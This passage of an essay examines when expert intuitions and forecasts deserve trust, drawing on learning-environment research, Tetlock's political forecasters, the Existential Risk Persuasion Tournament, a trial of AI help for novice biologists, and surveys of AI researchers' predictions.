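Feedback can also mislead. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, call an environment kind if the feedback is plentiful and accurate and the cases people learn from match the cases they will judge. An environment is wicked if the cases do not match, or if the feedback is poor or missing. The best-known example is a New York physician of the early twentieth century with a reputation for detecting typhoid early. He felt each patient's tongue before predicting the disease, and his predictions came true because his hands were spreading it.

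A less dramatic example is a manager who hires the applicants who impress him at interview. If 80 percent of them succeed, he may think he has a good eye for talent, but 80 percent of the people he rejected might have succeeded too. He never sees them at work, so another twenty years of hiring would not show him his mistake. More experience corrects random errors in what people have learned, but it may not correct errors caused by how their cases were selected.

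Kahneman and Klein still disagreed about how often professionals' intuitions are unskilled. Kahneman would replace people with formulas wherever possible and tends to see practical difficulties as obstacles to overcome. Klein sees the same difficulties as reasons for doubt, since a formula needs the right variables, many similar cases and stable conditions. In a review of 136 studies, formulas were more accurate in 63, people were more accurate in 8, and there was no real difference in the other 65. Kahneman and Klein agreed that formulas do so well because most of these tasks had weak cues, which people struggle to find and then apply inconsistently. People usually find strong cues for themselves. The nurses are therefore a better model than the interviewers for when to trust an unexplained verdict.

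### Which occupations qualify

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, suggested that researchers disagreed about experts because they had studied different kinds of expert. Decision researchers had looked mainly at people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while researchers who studied thinking had looked at experts in fields such as physics. He sorted occupations by how well their experienced members performed.

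| Performance | Occupations |
|---|---|
| Good | livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
| Poor | stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
| Good at some tasks, poor at others | nurses, physicians, auditors |

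Occupations in which experts judge well tend to have predictable outcomes, plenty of practice and useful feedback. Shanteau added that experts do better when the thing they judge stays the same. A soil sample does not react to a forecast about it, as an investor or a fugitive might.

The list is only a rough guide to individuals. Bolger (1995), in *Cognitive expertise research and knowledge engineering*, cites a study in which expert soil judges took account of materials irrelevant to the classification. He also explains that outcomes can arrive too late to provide feedback. A life insurance underwriter, for example, may not learn for decades whether a policy was a good risk. Bolger describes a review of more than fifty comparisons between clinical psychologists and novices, in which training improved accuracy but years of practice hardly did. Long experience is therefore weak evidence of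 skill unless people learn of their mistakes through their work.

### Weather forecasters and political experts

American weather forecasters have given the public numerical chances of rain since the 1960s. In the 1970s, Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler checked several years of these forecasts from the Chicago office and found that it rained about as often as the forecasters had said. Weather forecasters state a number every day and soon learn the result. In Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), Dan Gardner and the psychologist Philip Tetlock put them, along with bridge players, among the best-calibrated professionals anyone has studied.

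Tetlock himself studied people who forecast political and economic events. He recruited about 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, promised them anonymity, and collected their forecasts over almost twenty years on questions such as whether inflation would rise, fall or stay the same. According to Jason Collins, most of the experts in *Expert Political Judgment* had doctorates and they averaged 12 years of experience, but they barely did better than someone who gave each of three outcomes a one-in-three chance. They outperformed a group of Berkeley undergraduates, but a simple rule that predicted more of the same was slightly more accurate than the average expert.

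Gardner and Tetlock count about 28,000 predictions, while a review of *Superforecasting*, Tetlock's later book, gives 82,361. The figures agree if the larger one counts a separate rating for each of the three outcomes. About 15 percent of the events that experts had called impossible or nearly impossible happened, and about 27 percent of the events they had called certain did not.

The economist Bryan Caplan objects that this comparison flatters the random guesser. Jason Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that Tetlock asked hard questions and offered only sensible answers, so a guesser could not pick an absurd one, such as the economy growing by a million percent. Experts might have looked much better than chance on easier questions. Caplan's criticism of the comparison with guessing is fair, but the rule that predicted more of the same had to answer the same questions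 as the experts.

Kahneman and Klein blamed the environment for the experts' failure. They argued that long-term political forecasting is impossible because history turns on accidents, and asked how anyone could have foreseen the twentieth century if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had each been conceived as girls. But it is circular to infer from the experts' failure that politics is irregular, and then use that irregularity to explain the failure. Statistical models provide a separate test of whether politics is regular. According to Cato Unbound, formal models beat all the experts in Tetlock's study, so the events had some regularity, even if it was too weak for people to learn from experience.

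Late and ambiguous feedback would have made learning harder still. An expert who predicted the fall of a government could decide that he was right but a little early. Besides better feedback, weather forecasters have satellites and good computer models. They too are skilled only over a certain range. Gardner and Tetlock wrote in 2011 that weather forecasts became less accurate after three or four days and were worthless beyond about a week.

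### Why confidence is a poor guide

People cannot tell from how an intuition feels whether it came from skill. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Asked the price of the ball, almost everybody first thinks of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. About half the students at universities such as MIT and Harvard answered wrongly, as did 90 percent at some less selective universities.

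Kahneman and Klein say that confidence often depends on how well the information fits together, whatever its quality. At Abbottabad, the household's secrecy and lack of a telephone fitted the theory that bin Laden lived there, but they would also have fitted the red team's suggestion that the courier was working for a criminal. An analyst who kept finding such details would have become more confident, even if none of them did much to show which explanation was right.

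Among Tetlock's experts, those with a more confident manner tended to forecast worse. The group he called hedgehogs applied one big idea to many subjects. They were much more likely to call an event certain or impossible, and they did worse than random guessing. The foxes used many ideas, often said "however", and did somewhat better than chance. A weather forecaster's 95 percent deserves more trust than a hedgehog's because she has had years of feedback on how often such forecasts come true. Listeners can learn very little from a speaker's confidence unless they know how it has been corrected in the past.

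### Skill stops at the edge of a task

Nurses, physicians and auditors appear in both of Shanteau's lists because one person can be an expert at some parts of a job and not at others. Auditors may be good at checking unpaid invoices but worse at noticing signs of fraud. A financial analyst may be able to judge whether a company will prosper but not whether its shares are cheap. In *Expertise and bias*, Jason Collins describes a study in which doctors showed a bias towards persisting with something because of what they had already spent on it, in scenarios that had nothing to do with medicine.

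Klein stresses that real experts notice when a case is unusual, and that engineers and weather forecasters generally refuse questions outside their field. Kahneman worries more about professionals who move from a familiar task to one that only resembles it. Professionals may be more likely to stay within their expertise when they face consequences for their mistakes. An engineer will face them if a bridge fails, but a commentator may not if a prediction about the next decade is wrong.

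Performing a task and predicting how others will perform it are also separate skills. In *The Curse of Expertise* (1999), Pamela Hinds reported two experiments in which people with different amounts of experience predicted how long beginners would take to complete a task, one of which involved a mobile phone. The most experienced people made the worst predictions. They underestimated the time beginners needed, and the methods Hinds tried for correcting them did not help much. People with intermediate experience seemed to predict better. Practice may have made some steps so automatic that experts overlooked them, as the surgeons did when they described how to insert a shunt.

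*The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge* (Tullis and Feder, 2022) reports a related error. In four experiments, people studied trivia questions and estimated how many novices would know the answers. Their own knowledge consistently distorted their estimates. Tullis and Feder also cite research showing that teachers overestimate what their students know, even though teachers mark students' work all the time.

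The error can be written as a weighted average:

estimate = w × expert's success rate + (1 − w) × novices' success rate

If w is zero, the estimate is correct, and if w is 1, the expert assumes that everyone else succeeds as often as she does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a virologist completes a laboratory step 95 percent of the time, novices complete it 20 percent of the time, and w is 0.4. She will then estimate that novices succeed 50 percent of the time. If a procedure has five such steps and success on one doesn't affect the others, her estimates imply that a novice has a 3.1 percent chance of completing it, when the true chance is 0.032 percent. She overestimates the chance of success by a factor of 2.5 on each step and by a factor of nearly 100 on the whole procedure. Hinds's tasks were far simpler than growing a virus, so her results don't establish how large w would be for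 a virologist.

### Who has had feedback about AI

Nobody has had practice at predicting the effect of AI on employment in 2040, or the chance that AI will help someone start an epidemic in the next twenty years. There are no earlier cases of the same kind, and the results will arrive too late to teach the forecaster anything. Hogarth and colleagues count predictions beyond the range of past data as wicked, and these are extreme examples. But long-range forecasts usually depend on smaller questions, and experts do have relevant experience with some of them.

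| Smaller question | Who has had repeated, fairly prompt results | Where that experience runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Will the next model pass a certain test? | AI researchers who build and test models | Models many years ahead, and work unlike the tests |
| Which laboratory steps do beginners fail at? | Virologists who train students | Untrained people working alone with AI |
| Will this patient get worse tonight? | Hospital doctors and nurses | The effect of AI on a nation's health |
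| What will inflation be next quarter? | Economists who publish forecasts | An economy in which AI does much of the work |
| Will a political event happen within a year? | Superforecasters | Events decades away |

AI researchers probably have the best feedback, since they can predict how a model will do on a test and learn the answer in days or weeks. That could make a researcher's hunch about the next model worth something, even if she can't explain it. Her hunch about 2040 may feel the same to her, but she hasn't been able to check predictions that far ahead against results. Superforecasters have a similar limit. Most questions in the 2011 to 2015 tournament that made them known were about events between a month and a year away, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*.

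Economists get regular feedback, but their environment may not be predictable enough for them to learn from it. Gardner and Tetlock refer to economists' "nearly perfect failure to predict recessions". Virologists should learn which lab steps are hard from watching graduate students fail at them. But these students are selected and supervised, and the example of teachers suggests that contact with learners doesn't guarantee good estimates of what learners can do.

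Some of the most important smaller questions fall between two kinds of expert. A forecaster predicting how much next year's model would help a beginner in the laboratory would ideally have watched many beginners use many models. Experiments could provide that practice, and virologists have already forecast the result of one laboratory trial. Hogarth and colleagues describe a method that might help, in which people watch a simulation produce many outcomes, one at a time, until they can judge the probabilities. This works only if the simulation resembles the real process, so it could prepare experts for repeated laboratory trials much more easily than for the economy of 2040.

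An expert's forecast for 2040 may still be right, but it cannot come from trained recognition of such outcomes, so a listener needs some other reason to give it weight.

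## How domain experts, AI researchers and trained forecasters have done

Several studies have compared specialists' nearer-term forecasts, which can be checked, with those of trained forecasters. The largest is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The 169 participants were superforecasters and domain experts in about equal numbers. They made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, some for the next few years and some for the end of the century. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first forecast alone and then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers later merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the merged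 groups debated the questions again and revised their answers. Accurate forecasts for 2024 and 2030 could win prizes.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The institute published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. Among the expert and superforecaster groups, the most accurate scored 0.18 standard deviations better than the least accurate, and the difference was not statistically significant. On a bell curve, that is the gap between the median forecaster and one at the 57th percentile. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

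The groups tied overall, but their results on AI differed greatly. The table gives the probability each group assigned in 2022 to what then happened.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
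| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated how fast progress would be, the superforecasters by more. But the four tests were far from independent, because much the same improvement in language models drove the results in all of them. A participant who had foreseen that improvement would have done well on all four.

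On climate technology, by contrast, both groups overestimated progress, and the experts did so by more. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 320,000 tonnes and the experts 600,000.

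The tournament's AI figures are for domain experts, a wider category than AI researchers. These experts typically worked in university departments, research laboratories or think tanks. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* gives the views of "AI domain experts" separately, and reports that they generally expected AI to reach certain capabilities somewhat sooner than other participants did. But that group could include both people who train models and people who study AI policy. The institute gives one figure for domain experts on each AI result, so these figures don't show how the people who build the systems did.

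Individual participants of both kinds failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A rule that predicts no change will do well on nuclear attacks in every year without one, but it does not help estimate how likely an attack is.

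The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, which is like moving from the 50th percentile to the 84th. That improvement is more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups, so asking many people would have helped much more than choosing someone from the best group. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

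The organisers also hoped to learn whose views of the distant future deserved more trust. They sorted participants into four groups by accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This might mean that skill at forecasting the next three years is unrelated to skill at forecasting the next eighty. But the short-run questions were also poorly suited to separating the two sides. *Summary of posts* notes that participants agreed much more about AI in the near term than about its risks. If an optimist and a pessimist about 2100 make the same forecast for 2024, the result cannot support one over the other.

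The groups do disagree on one question due in 2030, which is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9 percent chance and superforecasters 1 percent. A yes would favour the experts by a likelihood ratio of 9, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only 0.99/0.91, or about 1.09. Both groups think a no is more likely, and we would learn almost nothing from it about which group to trust.

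### Forecasts of a laboratory trial

In 2025, virologists were asked how well beginners would do in a laboratory, a question closer to their daily work. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, was running a randomised trial of whether language models help such people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Over eight weeks that summer, 153 people with very little laboratory experience attempted a series of tasks. The main measure was how many completed all three core tasks. Five of the 76 people who had only the internet did so, compared with four of the 77 who also had the leading language models of the time.

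Before anyone knew this result, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict it. Parry, Williams and colleagues give the median forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*. The last column below divides the second percentage by the first to show how much help each group seemed to expect from the models.

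| | Success with internet only | Success with language models too | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists (17) | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters (30) | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All forecasters (77) | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Every group's median for the assisted beginners was too high, and the virologists' was nearly eight times too high.

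Neither chance nor dropouts explain an error of that size. With four successes among 77 people, the underlying rate could plausibly have been about 2 to 13 percent, far below 40 percent. Hong and colleagues counted the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as failures, but even among the 64 assisted participants who stayed, at most 6 percent succeeded.

The ranking of the forecasters is less certain. When Parry and colleagues compared the virologists with everyone else, the p-value was 0.065 for the assisted group and 0.179 for the other. Comparing superforecasters with all the experts gave 0.239 and 0.727. None of these is below the usual threshold of 0.05. When they repeatedly resampled the forecasters at random, the three groups kept the same order in just over 75 percent of the samples. The virologists probably did worse than the superforecasters, but 17 people forecasting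 one trial are weak evidence for any general claim about virologists.

The virologists' main mistake was to overestimate the beginners. They expected 30 percent to succeed with the internet alone, but only 6.6 percent did, and this forecast required no knowledge of AI. The mistake looks like the one Pamela Hinds found in people too practised at a task to predict how beginners would perform, though the trial's forecasters may have had other reasons for their optimism.

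The virologists may have been no worse than anyone else at predicting how much AI would help. Their two medians imply that the models would multiply the success rate by about 1.3, though this is only a rough guide, because the ratio of two medians need not equal the typical forecaster's own ratio. The trial's raw ratio was 0.8, but so few people finished that the true value could have been anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model, which gave a ratio of 1.3 for the three core tasks, with a range from 0.7 to 2.35. The superforecasters' 2.0 also lies within that range. The trial was too small to show who better predicted the models' effect, though it does show who better predicted what beginners can do.

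The trial also tested only models from mid-2025. After learning the result, the forecasters predicted that 7 percent of assisted beginners would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030.

Parry and colleagues also wanted to know whether the trial would change anyone's estimate of the chance that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered a second one. After seeing the trial's result, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

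The 15 people who had forecast the trial best were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. Their estimate fell from 0.18 to 0.10 percent. But their individual estimates had ranged widely, with the middle half between 0.01 and 0.725 percent, which overlaps almost completely with the range for the whole sample. As in the tournament, knowing who had forecast accurately did little to settle the larger question.

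### AI researchers on their own field

The longest record of what AI researchers expect comes from surveys that AI Impacts, a research group founded by Katja Grace, has run since 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first survey, discusses whether AI experts can foresee AI progress. It acknowledges that political experts had done worse than crude extrapolation, and that AI depends on scientific breakthroughs, whose timing nobody can predict. It also gives a reason for optimism, which is that progress in computer hardware, solar energy and several other fields has been strikingly regular over long periods, and AI researchers might be able to use similar trends in their own field to make forecasts. Many of the survey's questions were about the following decade, so the answers could later be checked.

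AI Impacts published the fourth survey in September 2026, but the researchers had answered it in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. About 10 percent replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them. Staff of the most advanced AI companies are probably under-represented, since those companies now publish less. The survey may therefore miss most of the people who get the quickest feedback on new models.

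In each survey, the researchers estimated when there would be a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Year of survey | Median answer | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The date moved closer every time, by 19 years in total. If forecasters use their evidence well, nobody can predict which way they will revise, because progress will sometimes be faster than they expected and sometimes slower. Three revisions in the same direction are a mild sign that the earlier dates were too late, especially as the 12-year jump between 2022 and 2023 followed the release of ChatGPT. But the respondents were mostly different people each time, and the event has not happened yet.

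The wording of the question changed the median forecast more than eight years of progress did. AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and also when they would be able to do every occupation. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. But the median answers in 2024 were 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations. In 2016 they were 2061 and 2138. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large.

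In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander suggests that many respondents had designed a vision program or a robot arm, had never considered the question, and made up an answer when asked. If so, their answers reflect little of what they know from their work, and it would be a mistake to treat the median of 2042 as the profession's considered view. The same caution applies to the survey's best-known result. The median researcher put the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power at 10 percent in 2024, up from 5 percent the year before.

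The surveys also included 32 milestones, such as writing a school history essay or folding laundry, and Alexander graded the forecasts in 2023. The researchers surveyed in 2016 did well. By his count, six milestones had arrived sooner than their median forecast, and six had arrived later or had not yet arrived. The researchers had even given 2023 as the date for the history essay. The only result outside their 90 percent interval was for the video game Angry Birds, where AI still could not beat the best human players.

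The forecasts from the summer of 2022 look much worse. As of 2023, nine milestones had been reached sooner than the median forecast and none later. That count is unfair because none of the 2022 forecasts had a date before 2024, so no milestone could have been late yet.

The size of the misses is better evidence. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10 percent chance of arriving as early as they did. If their probabilities had been sound, about three such surprises would be normal among 32 milestones. Three of the nine had been reached before the survey began. One of these was a poker program beating leading professionals, which happened in 2019 but which respondents expected in 2027. Five more came with ChatGPT, about three months after the survey closed, and the researchers had expected those to take between four and ten years. They were not much better at predicting the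 order of the milestones, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the expected and actual order.

Alexander points out that many forecasts in 2022 put milestones about as many years away as the 2016 forecasts had. Over those six years, the typical milestone date moved three years later. Someone who always says that a moderately hard task is about six years away will be right in 2016 if AI achieves the task in 2022, but wrong if they give the same answer again in 2022. The 2016 forecasts may therefore have done well partly by luck.

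A smaller set of contests compared AI researchers directly with trained forecasters, but accounts of the results conflict. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, began asking forecasters to predict AI scores on tests such as MATH. They underestimated progress. Sarma and colleagues say that superforecasters on the platform Hypermind made the largest errors, while Steinhardt himself and the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, made the best-calibrated forecasts. They also say that by the second year machine-learning researchers had improved and the superforecasters had not. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says instead that experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did.

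### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Every month, the Forecasting Research Institute now surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing group of AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. The institute also surveys members of the public. The panel's "median expert" is thus again a mixture, with economists' forecasts counted alongside those of people who build models.

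In late 2025 the institute asked the panel about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert expected the best score to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert had forecast.

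The miss is a little less dramatic than it looks in percentages. As a reader commented under the institute's post, the set had only 15 problems. The best models at the time of the survey had solved one each, the median expert in effect predicted two, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The reader added that the earlier models had solved three different problems between them.

The panel may have repeated the mistake the following spring. METR, which tests AI systems, measures how long a software task can be, in hours of a human expert's time, before a model's success rate drops to 80 percent. When the institute began its survey in April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts for the end of the year: 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for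 an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The institute has had trouble with wording too. It announced that the average expert gave a 23 percent chance to a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objects that the question asked what percentage of panel members would choose each scenario as the best description of 2030. A panellist who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23 percent of colleagues to call it rapid, would answer 23 while giving rapid progress no chance. The objection is correct about what the answers mean, so the 23 percent should not be quoted as a probability.

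Forecasts from a separate survey came much closer to the actual results on AI tests. At the end of 2024 and in early 2025, 421 people forecast AI's progress over the coming year for AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments. Most had some experience in the field, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to be able to do every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results.

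| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (a human expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
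| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

(During the survey, OpenAI announced a model that had already raised the FrontierMath score to 24 percent and the SWE-bench score to 71.7, so some respondents had a much shorter distance to predict.)

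These forecasters did well partly because they expected fast progress, and progress in 2025 was fast. But the SWE-bench result shows that they did not simply guess high. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were also no more accurate than those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Their forecasts of AI's effects outside the tests were worse. They expected about half the revenue the companies achieved and three times as much public concern as there was. Researchers can watch test scores from week to week, but few of these respondents would have been able to follow corporate customers or public opinion as closely.

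They also gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' biological, chemical and nuclear risk to "high", and OpenAI did so. Epoch AI connects this with a 2025 survey in which superforecasters and biology experts badly underestimated how much help models could give. Similar groups overestimated that help in the laboratory trial that summer. The two results are compatible because a company's risk rating is a judgement about what a model makes possible, whereas the trial measured how many beginners finished.

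### Whether the experts' differences were informative

Experts' errors depend on the subject, so a correction learned on one kind of question can make forecasts on another kind worse. Someone who had studied only the AI tests might have concluded that experts' forecasts are too cautious and should be scaled up. In the laboratory trial, doubling the virologists' forecast would have raised it from 40 percent to 80.

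The experts' errors were alike in that, in nearly all the published results where they differed from superforecasters, the experts expected more to happen. They predicted higher test scores, cheaper hydrogen, more captured carbon and more beginners succeeding. The institute has noticed the same tendency in its monthly panel. An exception is METR's measure, where the median superforecaster expected models to reach eight-hour tasks in 2028 and the median expert in 2030.

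The experts expected more change than other people did, which made them more accurate on the four AI results but less accurate on hydrogen, carbon capture and both halves of the laboratory trial. They were more accurate on four of the eight results, as we would expect if experts leaned towards change whatever the subject. A constant lean adds no information, because a listener who knows about it can adjust other people's forecasts without hearing the experts'. To be informative, the experts' forecasts would have to exceed other people's by more on the questions where the outcome turns out high.

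Eight results cannot show whether the experts knew anything that the trends missed. The four AI results had largely the same cause, and the institute chose which figures to highlight partly because they were surprising. Trend extrapolation was more accurate than individual forecasters, but this does not answer the question either, because a less accurate expert's judgement can still improve a formula. A direct test would extrapolate the trend for each question and check whether outcomes tended to exceed it where the experts had said they would. Doctors who treated stomach bleeding passed a similar test, but it took several hundred pairs of patients to show this convincingly. The tournament has so far resolved 38 questions.

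## What can justify a judgement that no test can check

Some of the tournament's questions are about the year 2100, and few of the people who answered them will live to see the results. Anyone who has to act on those answers now needs reasons to trust them that do not depend on a score. The available reasons depend partly on why a judgement cannot be tested.

### Why some judgements escape testing

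Some judgements can be tested, but only after they are needed. An engineer designing a sea wall today can't wait until 2100 to find out how much the planet has warmed. A judgement about a unique event, such as the raid on Abbottabad, can be checked against only one result. Researchers can partly get round this by scoring an expert on many different one-off events, provided that skill at judging one kind carries over to another.

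Some tests are possible but forbidden. The Dutch housing ministry once needed to know how far homes should be from sites that handle chlorine, ammonia and other toxic chemicals. That depends on what concentrations kill people, which scientists are not allowed to find out by experiment. *Expert Judgment for Climate Change Adaptation* (Thompson, Frigg and Helgeson, 2016) explains that toxicologists usually scale up from laboratory animals, but "humans are not 70 kg rodents".

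Other judgements are about what would have happened otherwise, and nobody can check them in a single case. Schünemann, Zhang and Oxman, in *Distinguishing opinion from evidence in guidelines*, imagine a man who had prostate cancer detected by a PSA blood test and is alive ten years later. Those are facts, but if he adds that the test saved his life, he is making a claim about what would have happened without it. A trial can test such a claim only for groups. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 1,000 unscreened men die of prostate cancer and 8 of 1,000 screened men do. Screening would seem to prevent two deaths per thousand, but nobody could say which two men it had saved.

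A forecast also can't be checked directly if it assumes something that never happens. If governments cut emissions, nobody will observe how hot the world would have become without the cuts, though scientists can still test the climate model used for the forecast by running it on the emissions that did occur.

Finally, people may not agree on what would count as a right answer. The tournament's organisers avoided this problem for artificial general intelligence by asking forecasters to predict what Nick Bostrom will say about it. Anybody can check that, but it makes the forecast partly about Bostrom. An agreed definition would solve the problem for some terms, but moral questions may never have an agreed test. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a field a cognitive island if only experts can recognise experts in it, because outsiders have no test of their own and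 no neighbouring field provides one. He thinks morality and art are the most likely examples.

### Success on nearby questions

The most natural substitute for a test is an expert's record on similar questions that do have answers. To justify trust, the record has to come from questions on which accuracy goes with accuracy on the untestable ones. If we measure both in standard deviations from the average expert, and ρ is the correlation between them, then our best guess is

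expected score on the untestable questions = ρ × score on the testable ones

An expert one standard deviation above average on the testable questions is at about the 84th percentile. If ρ, the correlation between accuracy on testable and untestable questions, is 0.5, we should expect her to be near the 69th percentile on the untestable ones. If it is 0.1, we should expect her to be near the 54th. Nobody can measure ρ directly, because the untestable questions have no answers to check against. Researchers could measure how well one-year accuracy predicts five-year accuracy, but they would still have to guess how far that relationship extends to untestable questions.

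Galileo faced this problem when opponents suspected that his telescope produced the mountains he saw on the Moon. The philosopher Robert Cummins says the proper response was to point the telescope at something of known size and distance. Irikefe's *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions* quotes Edouard Machery's reply that Galileo could check the telescope against towers on Earth but not against lunar mountains, and that opponents such as Martin Horky exploited the difference. A good theory of lenses would have given Galileo a reason to expect the telescope to work the same way at any distance, but we have no comparable theory of expert judgement.

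Skill sometimes fails to carry over even to a very similar task. Thompson and colleagues describe a study by Linda Mearns that compared pairs of climate models with the North American weather of 1980 to 2005. The pair that best simulated the monsoon in the south-west did worst on summer rain in the north-east. Thornton (2010), in *Clinical judgement, expertise and skilled coping*, gives a human example, quoting a consultant anaesthetist with 15 years' experience who "felt like a fish out of water" in the operating theatre next door. *Expert knowledge* makes a similar point about the nuclear engineers a government would consult after an accident like Fukushima. They know how to deal with a damaged reactor, but their views on the long-term prospects of nuclear power may rest on much shakier assumptions.

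The track record of a neighbouring field can also support an expert's judgement. Most people cannot tell good particle physics from bad, but anyone can see whether a nuclear reactor works, and the engineers who build reactors rely on particle physics. Nguyen calls this "indirect calibration", a term from the philosopher Philip Kitcher. A working reactor is evidence for the physics its designers used, but not for every theory that particle physicists hold.

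### Training, agreement, coherence and reasons

Training is a reason to trust someone's judgement if trained people are right more often than untrained people. Nguyen trusts a licensed aeronautical engineer because planes rarely crash, which suggests that the profession's standards are sound. Without a result like that, a licence shows only that its holder has learned what the profession teaches. Training may still rule out the worst answers. *Expert judgment in climate science* (Majszak and Jebeile, 2023) says that a climate scientist's knowledge keeps a judgement from being a wild guess or contradicting known physics. But many answers remain possible, and training won't necessarily favour the right one.

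Agreement among experts is strong evidence only if they could easily have disagreed. Suppose that a claim starts at even odds and five experts, each right 70 percent of the time, all say it is true. If their errors are independent, the odds become (0.7/0.3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, which is a probability of nearly 99 percent. If all five took their view from the same textbook, the probability is only 70 percent. A listener who hears only their answers cannot tell the two cases apart. Requiring a panel to agree makes this problem worse. *Structured expert judgment* (Curry, 2015), a blog post by a critic of the way climate scientists seek consensus, quotes the risk specialist Willy Aspinall's warning that imposed agreement will "promote confusion between consensus and certainty".

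A judgement is coherent if it fits the expert's other beliefs and the known facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes a theory on which beliefs are justified by coherence, after we have tested each against the rest and revised whatever conflicts. Incoherence can show that something is wrong before the outcome is known. For example, the AI researchers' median dates for every task and for every occupation cannot both be right. But coherence alone is weak support, because false stories can be coherent too, as the rival theories about the Abbottabad household were.

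Facts support a judgement more strongly if they could have contradicted it. An economist who thinks AI will do most office work by 2040 should probably expect certain kinds of office job to be disappearing by 2030. If she names those jobs now, the figures for 2030 will count for or against her view. But they will count for little if she would have expected the same jobs to disappear even if AI were not going to do most office work by 2040.

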